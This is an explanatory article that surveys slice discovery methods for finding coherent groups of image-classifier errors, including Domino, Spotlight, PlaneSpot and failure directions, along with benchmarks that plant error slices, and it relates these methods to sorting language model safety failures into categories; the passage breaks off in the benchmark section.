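# Slice discovery in computer vision as a precedent for categorizing language model safety failures

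## What slice discovery is and why it bears on language model safety

Slice discovery is the task of searching a machine learning model's errors for groups of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Each such group is called an error slice or, in some papers, a "blindspot". A slice is any set of inputs that share an attribute, such as chest X-rays without a chest drain. Researchers developed slice discovery mainly for image classifiers, between 2020 and 2023, and are still extending it.

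The X-ray example comes from Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The classifier's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist then labeled the test images for drains, which revealed that the AUC was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

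Eighty percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the overall figure. These cases also mattered least, because a collapsed lung is usually benign once treated but can kill if untreated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabeled subsets on which performance differs. Performance can differ because of a misleading cue like the drain, or because a subset is rare, badly labeled or hard to see. A hip-fracture model in the same paper detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

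Newer models have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pretrained image models, six of them trained on medical images, by fitting a simple classifier on top of each. Overall AUCs for collapsed lung ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. On the smallest collapses, the models detected 84% to 97% of cases with a chest tube but only 44% to 58% of cases without one. One model, MedImageInsights, detected 97% with a tube and 50% without. Because 457 of the 595 small collapses had a tube, its average across all of them was roughly 86%, which is not accurate for either group.

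The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without in another medical model. But some of their drain labels came from software, and three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain but were labeled as having none. Five images is a very small sample, but such errors could make a real difference look smaller.

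### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper that introduced a slice discovery method of the same name, stated the problem formally. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its correct label and $h$ a trained classifier. Suppose that the data contain $k$ slices, possibly overlapping, each of which captures a concept that an expert in the field would recognize. Write $S^{(j)} = 1$ when an input belongs to slice $j$ and $S^{(j)} = 0$ when it does not. Let $\ell$ be a score for predictions, such as accuracy, where higher is better. The model underperforms on slice $j$ if

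$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=0] - \epsilon .$$

That is, the average score inside the slice is lower than the average outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$. The right margin depends on the application. In their tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy as the score and ten percentage points as the margin.

A slice discovery method takes the trained classifier and a labeled dataset and returns a set of slicing functions $\psi^{(1)}, \psi^{(2)}, \ldots$. Each function takes an input and its label and outputs 1 if the input is in the slice and 0 if it is not. Because a slicing function uses the label, it can separate the two error slices that the drain cue creates: collapsed lungs without a drain, which the classifier misses, and lungs with a drain but no collapse, on which it raises false alarms.

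The method succeeds if, for every true slice $u$, it returns some function $v$ with

$$P(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1) > \beta ,$$

where $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. In words, a large enough share of what the function picks out must really belong to the slice. The method never sees the true slices, and with ordinary data neither does anybody else, so researchers can check this condition only where they know the slices beforehand. It is also a lenient condition. A function that picks out a small corner of a true slice can pass. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a method that returns "zebras with people" when the model in fact fails on all zebras. Someone who trusted that output would draw too narrow a conclusion.

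### Why a high error rate is not enough

It is easy to find a set of images on which a model underperforms. A model's accuracy on a hundred randomly chosen misclassified images is zero, so the set satisfies the inequality by a huge margin, but as Plumb and colleagues point out, there may be no single description that fits it. Without a description, nobody can collect more training images of the same kind or tell a hospital which patients the model will fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients. A children's hospital should probably not use that model, but it can only make that decision if it knows that the errors are related to age.

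The second requirement is therefore coherence, the degree to which the members of a slice fall under one concept that a person can understand. A coherent group such as "X-rays of men" is of interest here only if the model does worse on it.

A set of images can also appear to meet both requirements when it does not. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, and a method returns only the 10% it gets wrong. Every image in the set shows a zebra with people, and the model's accuracy on the set is zero, so a reader could easily conclude that the model fails on all such images. Plumb and colleagues raise this as a flaw in evaluations that only measure the error rate of whatever a method returns. The error rate has to be high across all the inputs that fit the concept, including the ones the model gets right. Whether people draw the right conclusion from coherent slices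 is a separate, empirical question.

Coherence is harder to define than underperformance. The formal statement includes a margin for underperformance but no equivalent number for coherence; it only assumes that the true slices are concepts an expert would recognize. Coherence also depends on the observer, since "no chest drain" means a great deal to a physician and perhaps nothing to a layperson. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a slice discovery method, still lists finding coherent groups of errors and explaining them in human concepts as the field's two fundamental challenges.

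### Data with and without columns

Coherent slices are easy to find in tabular data, because the condition that selects a group also describes what its members have in common. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) studies a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. It defines a slice as a combination of conditions on the columns, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". The model's log loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer, was 0.35 overall, 0.44 for people with bachelor's degrees, 0.49 for those with master's degrees and 0.56 for those with doctorates.

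Tables are hard to search because they contain so many candidate slices. Ten columns with five values each allow $6^{10} - 1$ combinations, about 60 million, since each column can take one of its five values or stay unrestricted. A model will appear to do badly on some of these by chance. Chung and colleagues note that even eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Their system therefore looks for large slices that can be described in few conditions and on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest of the data.

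An image's pixels can be treated as table columns, but a condition such as "the pixel in row 90, column 40 is bright" corresponds to no concept. The metadata stored with the image, such as the patient's age and sex, may not include the attribute that matters. CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, has no labels for chest drains. To get them, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate drain classifier on a labeled subset, ran it over the frontal X-rays and discarded the images on which it was unsure. This approach requires knowing in advance which attribute to look for.

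Metadata can also suggest the wrong explanation. Earlier studies had found that X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women, but the cause was unknown. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) ran a slice discovery method on pneumothorax classifiers and found that the best and worst slices differed in how many X-rays showed a drain. Men and women also had drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced drains between the sexes in the test set, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap had appeared as a sex difference because the metadata recorded sex but not drains.

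Free text has the same problem, except where researchers write the text themselves. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave a language model 160 questions about documents they had built from linked tables. They had designed some of the questions to need a long chain of lookups, so they knew which ones those were. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. Prompts from real users come with no such record. A program can count the words in a prompt or search for a keyword, but no log has a field for whether a request is disguised as fiction.

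### Embeddings as a substitute

Slice discovery methods for images use embeddings in place of the missing attribute columns. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, chosen so that similar inputs lie close together. BiomedCLIP, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 512 numbers. A method can then search the embedding space for regions where errors are concentrated, without anyone naming an attribute first.

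Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already tried a simple version in 2019. They clustered the collapsed-lung cases by the numbers their classifier computes just before its final output. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, against 84% in the cluster with few errors, so the clustering had roughly recovered the missing column. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the images with metal hardware, which appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

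CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, places images and text in one shared space, whereas a classifier's own embedding contains no words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. One network embeds the images and another embeds the texts. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, and so more than a billion false ones. After training, the embedding of a phrase can be compared directly with the embeddings of images, which makes it possible to describe a cluster of images in words.

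### The parallel with safety failures

A team that tests a language model for safety is in much the same position as the radiologist. It may have thousands of prompts that led to a safety failure, meaning a harmful response or a refusal of a request the model should have answered. It wants a few named categories that someone can act on. The team probably has some columns, such as the language of the prompt or a broad hazard label, but these may not reveal the pattern, just as age and sex did not reveal the drain.

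Several groups have already taken up the idea. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to toxicity classification and notes that sorting scattered error reports into coherent groups is laborious. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for plain-language categories of user queries that lead a model to violate a written specification of its character.

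The parallel assumes that someone can identify which responses are failures. X-ray collections come with labels, though imperfect ones. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in CXR14 came from written radiology reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Most prompts have no recorded correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge the response, and that judgment replaces $\ell(h(X),Y)$ in the inequality. If the judge is consistently wrong about one kind of prompt, the search can return a slice on which the language model's responses were not failures.

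It also assumes a reference population, the set of inputs whose average failure rate a slice is compared with. Failure rates can't be calculated from a file that contains only failures. Even when the file includes successes, the result depends on the comparison chosen. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it, and Stanford AI Lab compares it with the model's overall performance. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares it with other inputs of the same class. The long-chain questions of Repantis and colleagues had an error rate 57.5 percentage points above that of the other questions, but only about 29 points above the overall rate, because the long-chain questions were half of the test and raised the overall rate themselves.

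Finally, the embedding has to keep the feature that the failures share. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that embeddings often lose it, because training teaches a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, and some of that variation may cause the errors. They grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image, without a neural network embedding, and found that classifier performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, at times nearly twice as much. If the argument carries over to text, an embedding that places prompts by topic could scatter failures that are alike in how the user asked.

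## How methods find and describe error slices

Slice discovery methods differ in how they search an embedding space for errors and how they identify what the images they find have in common. Domino (2022) is a good method to examine first because it does both and later researchers have often used it as a baseline.

### Domino's embedding and mixture model

Domino starts with labeled images that the classifier did not see in training. It embeds them with CLIP rather than the classifier under test, so a user needs only the classifier's outputs. CLIP learned from internet images and probably represents X-rays poorly. For medical data, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained their own equivalents, one on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and another on 6,254 brain-wave recordings paired with neurologists' reports. Only the embedding model needs this paired text, and the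 images that Domino searches for slices need just labels and predictions.

The second step has to group images by both what they show and how the classifier got them wrong. One simple approach is to append the classifier's loss to each embedding as an extra number and then run ordinary clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often misses the error slices, probably because the other numbers in the embedding outweigh the loss.

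Domino uses a mixture model instead, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group is a candidate slice with four ingredients:

- a prior, which is the share of all images that belong to the slice;
- a bell-shaped distribution over embeddings, with its own center and its own spread along each coordinate;
- a probability for each true label;
- a probability for each predicted label.

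The model assumes that within a slice the embedding, the label and the prediction are independent of each other. For candidate slice $j$, write $\pi_j$ for the prior, $f_j$ for the distribution over embeddings, $p_j$ for the label probabilities and $q_j$ for the prediction probabilities. Image $i$ has the embedding $z_i$, the true label $y_i$ and the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$. Domino chooses the ingredients that maximize

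$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} \pi_j \, f_j(z_i)\, p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, q_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma} .$$

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner sum over the candidate slices. The user sets the exponent $\gamma$ (gamma), which controls how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. At $\gamma = 0$, the last two factors equal 1, and Domino becomes an ordinary clustering of images by appearance.

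The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each slice and re-estimating each slice's parameters from the images, weighted by those strengths. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started it from clusters of similar images, the resulting slices mixed error types, such as false alarms with correct detections. Domino therefore starts from the confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted labels. For a yes-or-no task, the table has four cells, and each candidate slice starts with nearly all its images in one cell. A little random noise lets slices that start in the same cell become different from each other.

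Because the model covers the whole dataset, many of its slices contain mostly correct predictions. Domino fits 25 slices and keeps those with the largest absolute differences between label and prediction probabilities, summed over all classes. If 10% of the images in a slice are labeled "bird" and the classifier predicts "bird" for 80%, the slice scores 0.7 for "bird" and 0.7 for "no bird", or 1.4 in total. A slice with no errors scores zero. A slice with many errors can also score zero if misses and false alarms are equally common, because they cancel in the totals. Starting each slice from a single cell makes such mixtures less likely.

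### What gamma trades away

A small example shows how gamma works. All the numbers in it are invented. An image shows an empty sky. Its label is "no bird", and the classifier predicts "bird". There are two candidate slices:

| | Prior | Embedding density | Probability of label "no bird" | Probability of prediction "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Slice B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

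The image's share in slice A is A's product divided by the sum of both products. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first two columns count, so A's product is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ and B's is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The share is $0.05 / 0.50$, or 10%, because the image's appearance fits both slices equally well and B is nine times larger.

At $\gamma = 1$ the last two columns also count. A's product becomes $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.036$ and B's becomes $0.45 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.0135$, so A's share is about 73%. At $\gamma = 2$ the label and prediction probabilities are squared, and A's share rises to about 98%.

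Each unit of gamma multiplies the odds in favor of A by 24, because $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ is 24 times $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. This helps collect false alarms in one slice, but it can also override appearance. Suppose the image looks much more like the images in B, so that B's density is 20 times A's. At $\gamma = 1$ the image still goes mostly to B, with 12% for A, but at $\gamma = 2$ A gets 76%. Slice A now contains an image that resembles the others in A only in how the classifier misjudged it. With enough such images, the slice has a high error rate and no common subject.

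Eyuboglu and colleagues set gamma to 10 by default. With equal densities, this would make the odds in the example about seven trillion to one in favor of A. Densities over many coordinates can also become extreme, and embeddings are long, although Domino shortens those of more than 256 numbers to 128. Suppose the two slices are equally spread out and the image lies one standard deviation from B's center on each of the 128 coordinates and 1.21 from A's. This modest difference in appearance favors B by roughly eight trillion to one, so the two slices come out nearly even. For the same reason, a single extra number for the loss has little influence.

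Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering Domino's gamma when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them, which in practice means looking at the images and trying again. Plumb and colleagues could tune gamma more systematically because they had 20 artificial test cases in which they knew every error slice. Domino recovered 48% of the slices at a gamma of 5, 72% at 10, 70% at 15 and 60% at 20. Nobody can calculate these percentages for an ordinary model, because its error slices are unknown.

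### Finding the words

Domino's last step picks a description from a long list of candidate phrases, which need not come from the dataset. For photographs of celebrities, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote roughly thirty templates, such as "a photo of a ___ woman", and had a language model fill in the blanks. They kept the 10,000 phrases that the model scored as most plausible. For general photographs, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into "a photo of ___". For X-rays, the candidates were 159,830 texts from physicians' reports.

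Domino embeds every phrase with CLIP's text network. It then averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, weighted by how strongly each belongs, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. The description is the phrase $t$ whose embedding $z_t$ gives the highest value of

$$z_t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}).$$

The average of a group of car photographs mostly represents "car", so subtracting the average of all car photographs leaves what is unusual about the group.

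Subtracting one average of images from another also helps because CLIP places images and text in separate parts of their shared space. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, scaled every embedding to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.18 between images and their own captions, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This offset is much the same everywhere, and the subtraction removes the part that all images share. Offsets averaged over whole classes had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall mean offset, compared with only 0.70 for single image-caption pairs. This suggests that a phrase can be matched to a group of images more reliably than to one image.

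Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, on a widely used image classifier that they turned into a car detector. The detector made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images, and scrolling through the mistakes revealed no obvious pattern. Domino returned a slice of 15 images, mostly cars that the detector had missed. Its descriptions of the slice suggested photographs taken from inside a car, which the images confirmed. Other slices contained racecars, police vehicles, vintage trucks and cars driving off-road.

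One slice contained images that seemed to have nothing in common. Domino's last step always returns the best-scoring phrase, even when no phrase fits, so a description is not evidence that a slice is coherent. Domino also can't describe a slice correctly unless the right phrase is on its list of candidates. If a classifier fails on X-rays without a drain and no report mentions the absence of a drain, Domino can find the slice but can't describe it.

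### Spotlight: a movable region of high loss

Eyuboglu and colleagues based their mixture model partly on Spotlight, a simpler method introduced in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021). Spotlight searches for one region where the model's average loss is as high as possible, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. It uses the activations from the last hidden layer of the model under test as the embedding.

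A spotlight has a center $\mu$ and a tightness $\tau$. Each input gets a weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert z_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right),$$

which is 1 at the center and falls to zero at the edge. An input halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.75. Writing $L_i$ for the loss on input $i$, the search looks for the center and tightness that maximize the weighted average loss

$$\frac{\sum_i k_i L_i}{\sum_i k_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S .$$

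Without the minimum size $S$, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst input. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Small spotlights were too selective to show any common theme, and large ones included too much. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data, where they needed summary statistics to see what a spotlight contained.

The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover every input and gradually narrows it. To find a second region, it reduces each input's loss in proportion to the weight that input received, so the highest-weighted input's loss becomes zero, and then runs again.

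On a classifier that predicted perceived gender from photographs of faces, five successive spotlights selected profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurry, badly lit and badly framed pictures. d'Eon and colleagues also divided the same embedding space into 50 clusters without using the losses. None had an average loss as high as the first spotlight's, because this kind of clustering tends to split a high-loss region among several groups.

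Spotlight returns no words, so the researchers named these groups themselves. That worked well for faces. For chest X-rays, they recognized images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but they could not interpret the other spotlights. They said this might be because they were not radiologists, so those slices may still have been coherent to a physician.

Spotlight also treats all errors alike. A confident miss and a confident false alarm can have the same loss, so one spotlight may contain both. Domino's separate probabilities for labels and predictions are meant to separate these two kinds of error. But mixing classes can be informative. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, spotlights found broad groups, such as tools, dogs and people at work, within which the classifier had trouble telling classes apart.

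### PlaneSpot: clustering on a flat map

Plumb and colleagues suspected that the number of coordinates was part of the problem, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the images of one class and reduces the classifier's own embedding of each image to two numbers. It does the reduction with scvis, a program that biologists use to tell cell types apart. Images that are close together in the original embedding tend to stay close together in two dimensions.

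PlaneSpot then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a small weight, as a third coordinate and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity, then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. In an invented example, a cluster with 40 errors in 100 images scores $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ and ranks above a cluster of 10 images that are all misclassified, which scores 10.

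PlaneSpot's two unusual choices, including the confidence and flattening the data into a map with few dimensions, both improve its results. On artificial images with known error slices, it recovered 57% of the slices without the confidence and 95% with the confidence weighted at 0.025, a small weight given that the map coordinates run from 0 to 1. In a separate set of tests, it recovered about 85% with a map of two or four dimensions, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. Flattening the data to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which can only project onto straight axes, lowered recovery to 70%.

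A flat map also has the advantage that a person can inspect it. Plumb and colleagues inspected maps of several well-known image collections and found that error slices reported by earlier researchers appeared as separate areas. Many were small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering program would be unlikely to return. PlaneSpot, like Spotlight, relies on a person to describe the slices.

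### Failure directions: separating right from wrong

The methods described so far group images and then check the groups for errors, or do both at once. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second, very simple classifier for each class to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original model would get the image right.

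The second classifier is a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between two groups and leaves as wide a margin as it can. It gives each embedding a decision value

$$d(z) = w \cdot z + b ,$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. A positive value predicts a correct answer and a negative one predicts an error. The vector $w$ points at right angles to the boundary, from the hard images toward the easy ones, so the opposite direction is the failure direction. Images far along it show the failure in its purest form.

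If the errors are scattered at random, no flat boundary will separate them from the successes. Jain and colleagues therefore use the simple classifier's cross-validated accuracy as an indication of how consistent the failure is. They average its accuracy on the model's correct answers and on its errors, so guessing scores about 50% even when errors are rare. The score does not measure how often the model fails. A model with a 3% error rate could score higher than one with a 30% error rate if nearly all its errors were on photographs taken at night and the other model's errors were scattered.

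Captions come from the same direction. Take a generic caption for the class, such as "a photo of a person", with embedding $r$, and a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", with embedding $c$. The difference

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r\rVert}$$

represents the added detail alone. The caption whose $\hat{c}$ has the most negative decision value becomes the description of the failure. No group of images comes into this step.

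Jain and colleagues first tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on data with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The model was about 91% accurate on the common combinations and about 55% on the rare ones. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. This result depends partly on a favorable setup, because the simple classifier learned from images with equal numbers of all four groups. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the same imbalance as in training, the method still detected the gender pattern, though it had fewer hard cases to learn from.

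Jain and colleagues next tested whether the method could name a group that was merely rare. CIFAR-100 contains 20 superclasses with five subclasses each; aquatic mammals, for instance, include beavers and dolphins. The researchers removed 75% of the training images of one subclass in each superclass, trained a model to predict the superclass, and then used the method to rank captions for the five subclasses. The rare subclass came first in 80% of the superclasses and among the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% for guessing. This test was much easier than a search over thousands of phrases because the true answer was always among five options. The researchers had also chosen the subclasses that a model found hardest even before they removed any images.

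The third example had no planted failure. On X-rays labeled as free of fluid around the lungs, the method mostly flagged images taken from front to back. These are usually less clear than the standard back-to-front images, for which the patient has to be well enough to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the X-rays with this label, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The method flags images that resemble the errors, so the model may well have classified a flagged image correctly. It flagged 28% of all the images, although the model had misclassified only 13%.

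The main weakness is that each class gets only one direction. If a model fails both on old women and on old people in hats, a single boundary can only blend the two patterns or capture the stronger one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Domino can more easily separate several failures within a class.

### Whose embedding

The four methods differ mainly in a few choices, which later methods have also had to make.

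| Method | Embedding | What it looks for | Number of groups | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP or a medical equivalent | Similar images with the same kind of error | 25 fitted, the worst kept | Phrase closest to the slice average minus the class average |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own | A region with high average loss | As many as the user requests | None |
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's own, reduced to two dimensions | Clusters by position and confidence | Set by a statistical criterion | None |
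| Failure directions | CLIP | A boundary between right and wrong answers | One per class | Caption furthest along the failure direction |

A model's own embedding reflects the distinctions the model makes, but it may leave out the feature that the errors share. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background. Its embedding would mostly represent land and water, so a spotlight moving around in it could hardly pick out one type of bird. Jain and colleagues point out that a model can also memorize the few images of old women in its training data, which places them far from new images of old women. When they ran their method in the model's own embedding, it did little more than reproduce the model's confidence. It did almost as well with features from another image network, not used for the task, as with CLIP, so the embedding's independence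 from the training data may matter most. CLIP's particular benefit is that the method can use it to caption the slices.

Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise found that CLIP worked better than the tested classifier's own embeddings, but the difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue. That makes sense, because a classifier that relies on chest drains, for example, has to represent them. It also seems compatible with the waterbird example, where the failures are combinations of a background and a label, such as waterbirds on land. The embedding supplies the background, and Domino uses the label as a separate input, whereas Spotlight uses only the loss alongside the embedding.

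A search that uses an outside embedding can also miss error slices. When Plumb and colleagues tested Domino on computer-drawn squares and circles, which look little like CLIP's training images, it recovered 64% of the known error slices. Replacing CLIP with the classifier's own embedding raised that to 80%. On photographs, Domino with CLIP did better than Spotlight. No embedding was best for everything, so it would be sensible to search in more than one.

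Spotlight and PlaneSpot need access to a model's internal representations, whereas Domino and failure directions need only its outputs. For a language model available only through a company's interface, Spotlight and PlaneSpot would have to use another model's embedding.

### How many groups

When a method forms too few groups, it puts different failures together. Plumb and colleagues examined the error slices that each method had failed to recover in their artificial tests and found that merging was a major cause. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in those slices were in groups that combined several true slices. In eight of the ten cases where PlaneSpot had merged the most, a person could easily see the slices as separate areas on the two-dimensional map, so the clustering had merged them, not the embedding.

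Using too many groups splits one failure across several of them, such as zebras with people and zebras without. This is probably a smaller problem than using too few, because readers can combine the groups they see but may never notice that a merged group needs splitting. But more groups also mean more to read. As a compromise, Domino fits more slices than it returns. In the car demonstration, Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 60 slices and kept 10.

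No method has a dependable way to set the number of slices, and *CB-SLICE*, published in 2026, still leaves it to tuning. *CB-SLICE* also fits a mixture model with a weight that works much like gamma, but it fits the model only to misclassified images. It then ranks the resulting slices, because some reflect noise and nobody has time to examine them all. Slices rank higher when the model mistakes their members for the same class and when those members lie close together, and very small slices rank lower. The ranking cannot account for how often the model classifies similar images correctly, because *CB-SLICE* clusters only the errors.

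### Averages, directions and ready-made concepts

A method can base its description on the average of a group or on what separates errors from successes. Jain and colleagues argue for the second because the average is only a proxy for the failure. In the CelebA test, their top captions for hard "old" faces included "a photo of a young woman who has heavy makeup on". The word "young" is odd for a class of old people, but the captions do identify the women the model misclassified. Domino's captions for its two slices included "a photo of tina turner" and "a photo of a hungry man". Both methods had found gender, but Domino described it with whichever phrases were closest to the average.

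The comparison is not quite fair, however. Jain and colleagues built their captions from CelebA's attributes, which gave fewer than 300 combinations, all sensible descriptions of a face. Domino selected its descriptions from phrases generated by a language model. Tina Turner could not have appeared in Jain and colleagues' list, so some of the difference is due to the lists and not the method.

The two approaches are also closer than they look. Suppose that a slice consists of all the errors in a class, which make up a fraction $e$ of its images. The class average is then $(1-e)$ times the average success plus $e$ times the average error, and Domino's subtraction gives

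$$\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}} = (1-e)\,(\bar{z}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{z}_{\text{right}}) .$$

This points in the same direction as a vector from the average success to the average error, so Domino's description already contrasts errors with successes in this special case. The two directions differ when a class has several kinds of errors, or when the slice includes many images that the model got right.

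A later method called LADDER uses the difference between these averages directly. According to a summary in *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, LADDER maps the tested classifier's embeddings into a space shared with text, subtracts the average embedding of misclassified images from that of correctly classified ones in each class, and retrieves sentences that match the result. Images that lack the attributes in those sentences become the candidate error slices. This approach suits failures that involve a missing attribute. For example, reports that mention a chest drain are easy to find, and the slice is then the X-rays that do not match them.

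All these descriptions depend on an outside model that maps images and text into a shared space. *CB-SLICE* argues that such descriptions are disconnected from how the tested model reached its answer, and so may be inaccurate or reflect the outside model's biases. Its alternative works only for classifiers that first predict human-understandable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the class from them. It changes one predicted concept at a time and measures which changes would move an image out of its slice. Few models are built that way, and for the rest, a description is a hypothesis about what the failures have in common.

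Other methods start from concepts instead. *FailureAtlas* (2025) traces the poor coherence of many earlier slices to embeddings that mix several attributes together. It notes that in more recent methods, people or multimodal language models first tag the images, and the slices are then formed from the tags. Each slice therefore has a description from the start, as it would in a table with labeled columns, but these methods can only find failures that match a tag someone thought of.

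Zhang and colleagues went further and replaced the images with text. They combined attributes into sentences such as "a photo of a gull on the ocean", embedded the sentences with CLIP, and fed the embeddings to a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. This works because the offset between image and text embeddings hardly affects the classifier's boundary. But in one test with photographs of everyday objects, a linear classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.73 on images to 0.56 on their captions. First subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average caption embedding from the captions raised the caption score to 0.66.

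A method that starts from a description can also treat membership in a slice as a matter of degree. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for tasks such as locating objects within an image, scores how well each case matches a stated hypothesis and checks whether the error rises steadily with the score. If a model has trouble with small, partly hidden objects, its errors should become more frequent as objects get smaller and more hidden. A steady rise across all the data, including the successes, is less likely to occur by chance than a high error rate within a cluster assembled from errors.

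## Tests with error slices planted in advance

Researchers cannot tell from a list of candidate slices how many of a model's error slices are missing or how many entries are spurious. They would need a complete list of the true error slices, and no such list exists for ordinary models. Plumb and colleagues point out that a collection of photographs contains far too many describable subsets for anyone to check them all. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a method that tags images and searches for combinations of tags with many errors, states that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods.

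Researchers therefore plant error slices. They choose a describable group of inputs, arrange for a model to fail on it, and check whether a slice discovery method finds the group.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large benchmark of this kind, now called dcbench, to test Domino. Each test case, or setting, consists of a labeled dataset, a model that does badly on at least one known slice, and a record of which inputs belong to that slice. The data came with annotations: celebrity faces with 40 labeled attributes, ImageNet photographs sorted into a hierarchy of classes, chest X-rays labeled for fourteen conditions, and 12-second recordings of brain waves. These existing annotations define the slices, so people had already named each one.

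The researchers planted three types of slice, based on causes of failure that they had found in the literature:

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class, so the model learns little about it.
- A correlation slice arises when the label usually goes together with some other attribute, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains. The slice contains the inputs where the two disagree.
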